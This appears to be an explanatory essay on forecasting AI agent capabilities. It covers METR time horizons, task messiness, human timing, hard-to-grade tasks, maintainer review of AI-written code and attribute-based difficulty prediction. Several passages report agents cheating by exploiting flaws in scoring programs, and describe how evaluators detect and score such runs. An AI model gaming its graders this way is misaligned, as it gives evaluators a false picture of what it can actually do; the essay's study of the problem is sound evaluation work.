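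*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, questions why completion time should measure every kind of difficulty. Tasks can be hard because they need physical energy, computation, persuasion or a scientific discovery. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. The essay questions whether there is any coherent sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard.

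The numbers in this example are a little unfair to METR, because its model uses the logarithm of time and so doesn't imply that a three-year task is three-fifths as hard as a five-year one. With the usual slope, the odds of success on the two tasks would differ by a factor of only about 1.6. But this strengthens the underlying point, because the model would treat the voyage and the discovery as nearly equal in difficulty.

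Invention also makes human completion time hard to define. METR can average several people's times on a programming task, but Shannon's five years are a single observation, from the person who succeeded. Nobody can repeat the measurement with people who haven't heard of information theory, and many equally long attempts at other discoveries produced nothing. Human completion time therefore can't be measured for this kind of work, so we can't test whether it is sufficient to predict difficulty.

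The essay's other main argument is that benchmarks contain problems with known, checkable answers, which are the easiest problems for developers to train models on. If so, benchmark scores will overstate what AI systems can do on other tasks, even when those tasks take humans the same amount of time.

Some readers replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty. They compared it to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers train larger models on more data. A regularity can be useful without an explanation, but the steady growth of the horizon on software tasks supports forecasts for similar tasks much better than forecasts for research that depends on new ideas, since METR's suite contains hardly any such research. One of METR's authors pointed to the paper's checks on more realistic tasks. The most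 informative check concerns how messy a task is.

### Looking for what time leaves out

To find out what else makes tasks hard, researchers can use the residuals. A residual is the gap between a model's observed success on a task and the success that its fitted curve predicts:

$$\text{residual} = \text{observed success} - \text{predicted success}$$

For example, if the curve predicts that a model will pass a two-hour task 67% of the time, and it passes in two attempts out of six, the residual is about −34 percentage points. The task is harder for the model than its length suggests. The researcher calculates the residual for every task, averages it over several models, and checks whether it is related to another attribute of the task, such as whether the agent can test its own answer. If human completion time were sufficient to predict difficulty, no other attribute would be related to the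 residuals.

Different models' residuals tend to be correlated. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.7 between the raw success rates of two models across tasks. When they subtracted the success rate predicted from task length and divided the difference by that prediction, the correlation was still 0.38. Some tasks are therefore unexpectedly hard for most models. This could be because the prediction leaves out other attributes that affect difficulty, but errors in the human times would have a similar effect. If METR has recorded a task as shorter than it is, every model will look unexpectedly bad at it.

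Kwa and colleagues tested messiness as one explanation. They listed 16 properties that they expected to be common in real work, rare in benchmarks and difficult for AI agents. A task gets a point if, for example, an early mistake can do permanent damage, the environment changes while the agent works, the agent cannot check its answer, or success depends on information the agent must find itself. Two contractors and a researcher rated the tasks.

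Each additional messiness point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (an R² of 0.251), which is a lot for a simple count. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every test of it was costly.

METR's tasks are mostly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The linear trend between messiness and success can't simply be extended that far, because going from 3 to 12 would lower the success rate by more than 70 percentage points, which is impossible for any task that models would otherwise pass less than 70% of the time. The study shows that messiness matters within the range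 of METR's suite, but its effect on much messier work is unknown.

The researchers chose the 16 properties partly because they had seen models struggle with them, so the effect of messiness may be smaller for later models with other weaknesses. However, messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the curve fitted to time already includes some of the effect of messiness, and the residual test misses that part. In a simple linear model, if an attribute has a correlation of r with log time, the test detects only a fraction 1 − r² of the attribute's separate effect. If r is 0.5, the test misses a quarter of the effect.

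Messiness didn't seem to slow progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier half. If this continues, messy tasks will still lag behind tidy ones, but the gap won't widen.

Intuitions about what makes a task hard for AI can also be wrong. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents and made it messier by replacing the file names with meaningless ones and no longer saying which report contained the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact report name given in the instructions, which differed slightly from the real one, and guessed when it found nothing. There were only about a hundred runs in total, so luck may explain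 some of the improvement, but the results show no sign that the changes made the task harder for o1.

### A larger test that found almost nothing

In 2026, a researcher used METR's task data and software to run a larger residual test with newer models. GPT-5.4 graded METR's longer tasks on about 25 factors, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions. It graded them from inside each task's environment, with the tools an agent would have. The researcher then compared the answers with the average residuals of four models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic.

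The factors came from popular theories about where AI agents do best. One is that agents are strongest on software tasks that are easy to check and don't need new ideas. Another is that agents do well when they can improve a solution in small steps using methods they already know. Other factors included whether the task resembles the tasks developers train agents on, whether the agent gets useful error messages, and whether a team could split up the work.

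Before running the full analysis, the researcher registered three factors as the most promising. All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one was in the wrong direction. In the wider set of factors, only one was barely significant on one of three measures. That factor was whether a model could solve the task by combining approaches it had already learned. With so many comparisons, even this result is weak evidence.

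The researcher still believes that AI agents are much better at some kinds of task than at others, and gives several reasons why the test may have missed it:

- All the tasks are software tasks that a program can grade, so they may differ too little from one another.
- Some of the factors were vague, and the researcher checked only a limited number of GPT-5.4's grades. The model also had no sample solutions to show how much original thinking a task needs.
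- A yes-or-no answer throws away information about degree.
- Errors in the human times, or a success curve with the wrong shape, would add noise to the residuals.
- A run in which the model cheats counts as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task honestly.
- Several factors may matter at once and be related to each other in complicated ways.

By a rough calculation, the test could easily have missed moderate effects. With 150 tasks (an illustrative number) and a correction for 25 comparisons, a correlation has to be above about 0.25 to count as significant. Noise in the grades weakens the correlations the test can observe. If GPT-5.4's grades correlate 0.6 with the truth, a real correlation of 0.4 shows up as 0.24, just under that threshold. A factor's effect would be even harder to detect if nearly all the tasks got the same grade on it, which may well be the case for the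 need for new ideas.

The null result can also be reconciled with the messiness study. An R² of 0.251 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the residuals and the full messiness score. If all 16 properties contributed equally and independently, each would have a correlation of only about 0.125 with the residuals, well below what the later test could detect. Many small influences could therefore add up to a large one without any of them being detectable individually. Using several attributes together to predict difficulty might then succeed even though testing them separately failed.

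The researcher took the result as moderate evidence that we can't easily describe what AI agents are good at in terms of simple, objective properties. That seems right for single yes-or-no factors within METR's suite, but the result is little evidence about tasks without automatic grading, where checking the output could matter much more. The researcher's best guess, after reading many transcripts, is that whether a task resembles the model's training and whether the model can improve its solution step by step explain most of the unevenness.

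### Timing people on long tasks

Using completion time to predict difficulty requires human times, which become harder to get as tasks grow longer. In the original suite, METR had measured times for 148 of 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. Kwa credits Tom Cunningham with the point that most of the longer tasks lack measured times. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

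People also often fail at long tasks. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below 50%. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish in six hours each, and three give up after four hours each. The task takes six hours if we count only the successes, but 12 hours if we divide the total time all five people spent (24 hours) by the number of successes (two). METR used this second measure for some benchmarks in its comparison of domains, but not for its own suite.

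Neither measure is clearly right. METR's contractors earned bonuses for finishing tasks and for finishing them fast, which gave them a reason to give up early and move on to an easier task. Many also failed because they lacked the expertise. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon the same way as a model's and got only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low.

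Familiarity with the work makes a bigger difference than any of this. On issues from METR's own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents performed roughly as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's task lengths therefore represent how long a newcomer would take. A manager judging whether an agent can do a job that takes an experienced employee 20 minutes would need to compare it with a much longer task on METR's scale.

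Completion times for short tasks can include a lot of overhead, though this problem matters less for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The number of tasks also limits these measurements. Measuring a horizon of 16 hours requires many tasks of about that length, with the model passing roughly half of them. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, the 50% point lies beyond the data, so its estimated value depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was already more than four times the estimate. Kwa wrote in his January note for METR that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

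Having few tasks also makes the benchmark easier to train for. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original graph has just 14 tasks in an important range, around a few hours long, and most are cybersecurity challenges or machine learning projects. METR has published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could generate or buy training data that resembles them. The horizon would then rise faster than the model's ability on other work of the same length.

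How cheating is scored matters more as models improve. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious ones and decide the final score. Suppose a model passes 40% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks without cheating, cheats in 20% and fails the other 40%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out, and 60% if they count as passes. With METR's usual slope, the horizon would be about 5, 8 or 13 hours, respectively.

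None of the three choices is obviously correct. Treating cheating as failure understates what the model could do if it tried honestly. Leaving out the runs where it cheated assumes it would have done as well on them as on the others, and counting them as passes credits the model with work it didn't do. A horizon for a model that cheats often should be reported with figures for at least two of these choices.

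METR's public tracker now uses the enlarged suite from January 2026, with six attempts per task. As of 2 September 2026, the last model added was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May, the day METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The tracker had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says its capacity is limited and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a model's absence doesn't necessarily mean it was too capable to measure. Measuring horizons much beyond 16 hours will require longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that long, realistic tasks often have success criteria too complex for a program to check.

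## Sampling tasks that are hard to grade

Benchmarks rarely include fuzzy tasks, which are hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear or the result is hard to check. Redesigning a confusing settings page is fuzzy because people can disagree about what counts as an improvement. By contrast, a few test dates are enough to check whether a date parser handles leap years.

Benchmark designers leave out tasks that are hard to grade because they want to run the same tasks on every new model, and paying people to mark every answer is slow and expensive. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the difficulty of verifying answers often limits evaluation to mathematics, programming and short questions. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out, METR's time horizon paper lists automatic scoring as a systematic difference between its tasks and real ones.

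Benchmarks built from real jobs go through similar filters. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* describes a dataset limited to fixed-price, single-milestone jobs that pass an automated feasibility check. Each filter is sensible, but together they probably remove many of the jobs in which client and freelancer have to work out what the client wants.

Fuzzy tasks are probably harder for AI than clean tasks of the same length, partly because checkable problems are the easiest to train models on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

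### When the agent can check its own progress

A task can be easy to grade without giving the agent any feedback while it works. Anyone can grade a forecast of next month's sales once the month is over, but the agent has to submit it before then. Conversely, a client's comments on each draft of a logo help the agent improve it, but the people running a benchmark can't bring the client back to grade each new model.

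Easy grading helps developers during training, while feedback during the task lets the agent find and fix its own mistakes. The Fulcrum researchers think models do much better with such feedback, though they call this common lore. The larger residual test described above found no clear effect of checkability, but a program could grade all of its tasks.

Tasks that are easy to grade can still be hard for models. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of professional work with verifiable outcomes, but frontier models fully pass less than 1% of its hardest tier on average, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026).

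### How missing tasks distort a trend

The earlier example showed how the mix of clean and fuzzy tasks changes a single score. To extend it to a trend, suppose a model succeeds at 80% of clean two-hour tasks and 30% of fuzzy ones (all numbers here are invented). It scores 75% on a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are clean (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%), and 50% in a job where only 40% are.

A forecaster who knew the success rates on clean and fuzzy tasks, and the mix of the two in the job, could correct the score by reweighting it. But the success rate on fuzzy tasks is hard to estimate from a benchmark that is 90% clean. METR's original suite had 14 tasks of one to four hours, so if 10% of them were fuzzy, the estimate would rest on one or two tasks.

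If the model's success rate also falls with task length at METR's usual slope, and its time horizon doubles every six months on both kinds of task, then its horizon is about ten hours on clean tasks and 45 minutes on fuzzy ones. Its horizon is about eight hours on the whole benchmark and two hours in the job.

If the mix is the same at every length, the omission changes the level of the trend but not its slope. The job is always two doublings, or 12 months, behind the benchmark.

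Long tasks may well be fuzzier than short ones, though. A ten-minute task is often a specific fix, while a month-long project usually includes deciding what to build. Suppose that 60% of two-hour tasks in the job are fuzzy and that the share rises by ten percentage points with each doubling of length, reaching 100% at 32 hours. The months until each horizon are then:

| Time horizon | Benchmark, 10% fuzzy | Job, always 60% fuzzy | Job, fuzzier at greater lengths |
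|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0 | 12 | 17 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 18 | 25 |
| 32 hours | 12 | 24 | 32 |

In the last column, the horizon doubles about every eight months instead of every six. A forecaster who noticed the 12-month lag at two hours and delayed the whole trend line by 12 months would still predict the 32-hour horizon eight months too early.

The slowdown is temporary because the fuzzy share can't exceed 100%. Beyond 32 hours, the horizon in this example again doubles every six months, about 22 months behind the horizon on clean tasks. The total delay depends on the gap between the clean and fuzzy horizons, so it could grow or shrink if progress on the two kinds of task differs.

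There seem to be no good measurements of how the fuzzy share changes with task length in real jobs. METR's suite can't provide them because it reflects what METR could score. METR noted in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that revising the suite had shown how important it is to define the distribution of tasks one wants to measure.

### The same code under two graders

METR has compared automated tests with human review of the same AI-written code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports the first comparison, the small one mentioned earlier, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts without ever seeing them. The 18 issues came from two large open-source projects and had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

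METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the attempts, including four that passed. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers estimated that making a passing attempt fit to merge would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had therefore done a good deal of useful work, although the pass rate under human review was zero.

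Four attempts is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing attempts were fit to merge, all four would be unfit one time in 16. The maintainers also didn't review the attempts, and a METR researcher advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a much better test. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a codebase, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one.

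The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for inconsistency among reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

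The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers usually revise their code after a review. Many rejections were also for poor code quality, including failure to follow a project's conventions, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these problems. The gap may therefore close faster than one caused by a lack of ability.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one change can reject other valid solutions. METR checked a small sample for such cases and found a wrongly rejected solution for one of 27 issues, so correcting for them hardly changed the results.

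Whether the gap is growing matters for a forecast. The automated score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the score.

Even if scores really do rise by fewer points per year under human grading, the cause could be a constant handicap rather than slower progress. In the basic success model, a rise from 40% to 70% takes 1.25 units of ability. The same gain in ability would raise a 15% acceptance rate only to 38%, a rise of 23 points instead of 30.

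METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. The ratio between the two horizons varied erratically across models, from about two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about twenty for GPT-5. These horizons are rough because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR draws no conclusion about how fast the horizons are growing.

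All of these issues had passed the filters for an automatically scored benchmark. The study measures how much a fuller standard lowers scores on fairly clean tasks. It doesn't cover the tasks that the filters remove, where the drop could be larger.

Real merge decisions on public code are a poor source of human grades. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in its data received no recorded review, and only about 16% had visible human involvement. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) studied 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter dominated the outcome.

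Reviewers also react to whether work is labelled as written by a human or an AI. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of 239 respondents said they would be likely to accept new tests by a human author without further explanation if the automated checks passed, compared with 61.5% for AI-generated tests. Studies with human graders should therefore hide who wrote the work, as METR tried to do.

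### What MirrorCode adds

The tasks in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, are almost the opposite of fuzzy. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It gets the documentation, can run the original program on any input, and can score its own code on a set of visible tests any number of times. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, so a table of memorised answers won't work. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test.

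Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 44%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes the benchmark's paper, which reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and another four had a run above 99%.

The best-known result comes from rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they didn't solve the task. METR gives the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 a 12-hour time horizon. At METR's usual slope, a model with that horizon should pass about 16% of two-week tasks and 3% of 17-week tasks.

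Constant feedback may make tasks far easier for AI than their length suggests. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, one of MirrorCode's developers, suggests that such a precise specification lets agents roughly track their progress and keep going. But he stresses that the human times are guesses, and he is puzzled that models don't seem to be equally strong on all of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that also has clear goals and feedback.

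The high scores could have other explanations. MirrorCode allows far more spending than most coding benchmarks, including one run that cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. The original programs were probably in the models' training data, although the models solved some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed others that did. A more direct test would remove the visible tests and the working copy of the program, add enough written detail to keep the task possible, and score the result with the same hidden tests. Any drop in scores would come from the lost feedback rather than a change of grader.

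MirrorCode's design also makes it difficult to cheat, and cheating has become a serious problem for automated scoring. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts classified as cheating, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

### Collecting fuzzy tasks from ordinary work

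The Fulcrum researchers propose getting fuzzy tasks from engineers and researchers as they do their normal jobs. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Before starting, the engineer saves a snapshot of the repository and writes down the rough intent.
2. The engineer does the work and saves the finished solution.
3. An AI model expands the rough intent into a specification that an agent can carry out, and drafts conditions for judging the result. A person checks that both are sensible.
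4. An agent attempts the task from the original snapshot.
5. An AI judge grades the attempt against the conditions, or the engineer grades it.

For example, an engineer might write "make the nightly import less fragile" and spend two days on it. The work turns out to involve retrying failed downloads, rejecting malformed records and sending a readable alert. These become part of the specification, and the judging conditions might also include whether the code would be easy to maintain.

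The main advantage is that grading is quick. Someone who has just finished the job knows the pitfalls and can judge whether the agent's version would have been an acceptable substitute, while a stranger would first have to learn the codebase. The researchers expect grading to take less than 5% of the time needed to create the task.

That figure leads to a budget, which they credit to Thomas Kwa. Grading a task over its lifetime should cost about as much in total as the original human work (the baseline). At 5% per grade, this pays for 20 grades. If a ten-hour task costs $1,000 in labour, each half-hour grade costs $50, and 20 grades cost another $1,000. With six attempts per model, as on METR's tracker, the budget covers only three models.

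Some attempts take much less than 5% of the baseline to grade, since a clear failure is quick to recognise. Suppose clear cases take 1% of the baseline and close calls take 17%. Grading twenty attempts would then take 100% of the baseline if five were close calls, and 180% if ten were. Grading would therefore take longer as models approach a 50% success rate, where a forecaster most needs the results. METR asked its maintainers to record both their reviewing time and how long a proper solution would take them, so its data could provide a first check on the 5% estimate.

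One weakness of the procedure is that writing the specification after the work is done removes some of the task's fuzziness. In the import example, the agent is told about malformed records, which the engineer had to discover. Giving one agent the rough intent and another the full specification would show how much this matters.

The engineer also knows which solution is the agent's and may prefer their own approach. A second reviewer who sees both versions unlabelled could check for this on a few tasks. The engineer's memory of the task also fades, so grading a model released a year later may cost much more than 5%. Abandoned projects never produce a finished solution, so the collection will still over-represent work that went reasonably well.

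### When nobody can grade reliably

A reliable AI judge would remove most of the cost of grading, but the evidence on very fuzzy tasks is discouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human label 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

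A poor judge compresses the differences between models. If a judge is right with probability q whether an attempt is good or bad, a model with true success rate p gets an observed score of

$$(1-q) + (2q-1)\,p$$

With a judge accuracy of q = 0.6, a model that really succeeds 20% of the time scores 44%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 56%. Telling two models apart takes about 25 times as many attempts as with a perfect judge, or about 3.4 times as many if q is 0.77. More attempts won't help if the judge consistently prefers a certain style of answer. These accuracies are for choosing between proposals. AI judges may be much better at checking code against written conditions, so these figures are only illustrations for the pipeline.

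Human graders also have trouble with such work. The researchers' estimated agreement on the proposals was 53% before any discussion. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues let them discuss their disagreements and kept only the preferences the researchers felt strongly about, and to 77% in the final set, which includes only pairs with clearly different scores. The discussion probably improved some judgements, but the filters removed the proposals that were hardest to compare, so even this benchmark of fuzzy judgements undersamples the fuzziest cases.

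For strategy documents or exploratory research, it may be impossible to write good judging conditions. In an interview, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggests using institutions that already judge such work. He gives the example of Google's entry to the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the competition's own judges marked anonymously with their usual rubrics. Peer review and fiction prizes could work similarly, although results would come slowly and some fields are already short of reviewers.

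METR notes that if AI judges can supply useful training rewards for subjective work, the gap between automated and human grading is less likely to be a lasting barrier. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that models' current handicap on such tasks will stay constant.

Evaluators can also test fuzzy skills through longer tasks with a clear final result. An agent given an ambitious research goal has to set priorities, divide its budget and decide when to abandon an approach, even if a program can score the outcome. The Fulcrum researchers think this could work but would be expensive.

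Long tasks can be a poor substitute for tasks that are hard to grade. MirrorCode's tasks, for example, are very long but still give the agent precise feedback throughout. Rebuilding a large program may require good decisions about its structure, but the agent never has to decide what the program should do. A long task is a better substitute if the agent has to make that kind of choice and learns only much later whether it was right. Researchers could test whether long tasks are a good substitute by having people grade a few dozen fuzzy tasks and checking whether scores on the long tasks predict which models do well on the fuzzy ones.

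## Predicting difficulty from several task attributes

If fuzzy tasks are harder for AI than clean tasks of the same length, a forecaster should record how fuzzy each task is as well as how long it takes. The Fulcrum researchers extend this idea to an attribute portfolio, a set of attributes recorded for every task and used together to explain difficulty. They suggest starting with labour cost, elapsed time, task value, and the information a human gave an AI system when they did the task together.

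### What each attribute might add

Labour cost is the hours people worked on a task multiplied by their hourly rate. A client can get a quote in advance, but the true figure is known only after the work is done. Labour cost distinguishes tasks that take equally long but need different skills. For example, ten hours of work might cost $400 from a junior programmer and $2,000 from a chip designer (invented figures). It is less clear whether the chip designer's task is also harder for AI, since models are trained on a lot of specialist literature that junior programmers haven't read.

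Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of a task to its finish, including any waiting. Project records often contain it, so nobody has to time the work, but it too is available only afterwards. Three hours of work can take two weeks because the engineer needs another team's approval or has to wait for an experiment to finish. Slow feedback and coordination may well be difficult for agents, and human completion time leaves them out. But elapsed time also includes delays unrelated to difficulty, such as the engineer's holiday.

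A client can state a task's value before the work starts, even if nobody has done anything like it. Price barely predicted success on SWE-Lancer, but it might still improve a prediction that already uses the number of hours a task takes. An unusually high price per hour could mean that the job needs a rare skill, although it could also just mean that the job is urgent.

The most unusual of the four attributes is the amount of information a human supplied, which can in principle be counted in bits. Picking one of eight equally likely options, for example, supplies three bits. Message length is a poor substitute, because a person who pastes in a 2,000-word error log may add nothing the agent couldn't have found, while "the client means the old invoice format" may be all the agent needed. This attribute comes closest to measuring what the AI system lacked, and it is available for tasks that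 AI can do only with help. But someone has to do the task with an AI system first, and a better system would need less help, so the figure is meaningful only if the model is named.

Other attributes describe how hard it would be to train an AI system for a task. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, suggests reasoning from the availability of training data, the cost of reward signals, and the capabilities and resource use of the human brain. A reward signal is the score that reinforcement learning needs for each attempt. As a hypothetical example, scoring 10,000 attempts would cost $100 if a program checked each one for a cent, but $500,000 if each one took $50 of an expert's time. Developers will probably train much sooner on tasks that a program can check cheaply.

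If people can do a task, the brain's resources are enough for it. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. Developers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they have at least as much training data as a person sees. He concludes that in many domains AI still lacks learning algorithms as good as the brain's.

AI's algorithmic disadvantage relative to people differs between tasks. People are probably very efficient at seeing and moving, and much less efficient at scientific reasoning. Erdil therefore expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has a larger data advantage and a smaller algorithmic disadvantage. He treats a need for scientific skill as a reason to expect automation, unlike an influential 2023 study of jobs, which treated it as a reason to expect resistance to automation.

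These attributes are appealing because someone can judge them before any AI system can do the task. However, Erdil supports his approach with examples of failed extrapolations, and doesn't rate a set of tasks and test the ratings against results. Counting similar examples in public data or estimating the price of a grader is feasible, but rating an algorithmic disadvantage consistently would be much harder.

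### From attributes to a probability

To use several attributes at once, a forecaster needs to know how much weight to give each one. Past results can supply the weights:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each task that AI systems have attempted, and the ability of each system, with the basic success model from item response theory.
2. Record the same attributes for all of these tasks, as numbers.
3. Find the weights that best reproduce the estimated difficulties.
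4. Record the attributes of an untried task and use the weights to predict its difficulty.
5. Put the predicted difficulty and a system's ability into the success model to get a probability.

Step 3 is a regression. If d is a task's estimated difficulty, x₁, x₂ and so on are its attributes, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights and c is a constant, ridge regression chooses the weights and the constant that minimise

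$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} \big(d - c - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2 - \dots\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots\big)$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. A forecaster usually chooses λ by holding out part of the data, fitting the weights on the rest with several values of λ, and keeping the value that gives the best predictions on the held-out part.

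The penalty matters most when there is little data or when attributes overlap. With a single attribute that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary weight by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of tasks. If λ is 25, the weight shrinks by 20% with 100 tasks and by 71% with ten. If two attributes are identical and their weights should add up to 1, weights of 10 and −9 fit the past data as well as 0.5 and 0.5. But the squares of the first pair add up to 181 and those of the second to 0.5, so ridge regression gives the equal weights.

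Here is an invented example with three attributes: human completion time in hours, how hard the result is to check (from 1 to 5), and how unfamiliar the task is (from 1 to 5). Suppose the regression gives

$$\text{difficulty} = -1.5 + 0.6\,\log_2(\text{hours}) + 0.5\,(\text{checking}) + 0.4\,(\text{unfamiliarity})$$

The weight on time is close to METR's usual slope. For an AI system with ability 2, the predictions for two tasks that each take four hours are:

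| Task | Checking | Unfamiliarity | Predicted difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that a test reproduces | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Redesign a confusing settings page | 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 29% |

A forecast based on time alone would have to give both tasks the same chance.

### Fifteen ratings on four coding benchmarks

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, April 2026) tested this procedure on published results from four benchmarks. Two were SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which has similar but harder tasks from a wider variety of projects. The third, Terminal-Bench 2.0, tests work on the command line. The fourth, GSO, requires the agent to make a program faster, to at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version, without breaking anything.

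AI judges rated each task on 15 attributes. Claude Opus 4.6 read the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, and rated 12 of them, mostly on scales from 1 to 5. These 12 included how much specialist knowledge the task needs, how unusual it is, how specific the error description is, how hard a solution is to verify and how complex the reference solution is. GPT-5.4 explored the codebase and rated the other three: the codebase's size, how spread out the fix would be and how complex the programming languages are. Human completion time was not among the 15 attributes.

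As an alternative, Ge and colleagues used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Embeddings may capture attributes that nobody thought to list, but people can't interpret the numbers.

They measured the predictions with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Suppose a predictor gave 80% and 40% to two runs that succeeded, and 60% and 20% to two runs that failed. Matching each successful run with each failed run makes four pairs, and the successful run has the higher prediction in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

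| What is predicted | Baseline | 15 ratings | Ratings and embeddings | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
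| Unseen benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The baseline assigns each new task the agent's average success rate. It beats guessing only because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. The upper bound comes from a success model fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted. On new SWE-bench Verified tasks, predictions from the 15 ratings closed 54% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound. On the other three benchmarks, they closed 30% to 33%.

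In the last two rows, the weights came from the three other benchmarks. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, since real work is always a new benchmark in some sense. It also required putting agents' abilities on a common scale, which is hard because few agents appear on more than one leaderboard. Ge and colleagues therefore calculated each agent's ability as the sum of an ability for its language model and an ability for its scaffold, since individual models and scaffolds appear on several leaderboards more often than whole agents do. The ratings closed 37% of the gap on SWE-bench Pro and 39% on GSO, though the gain on GSO is uncertain (0.106, 95% interval 0.040 to 0.166).

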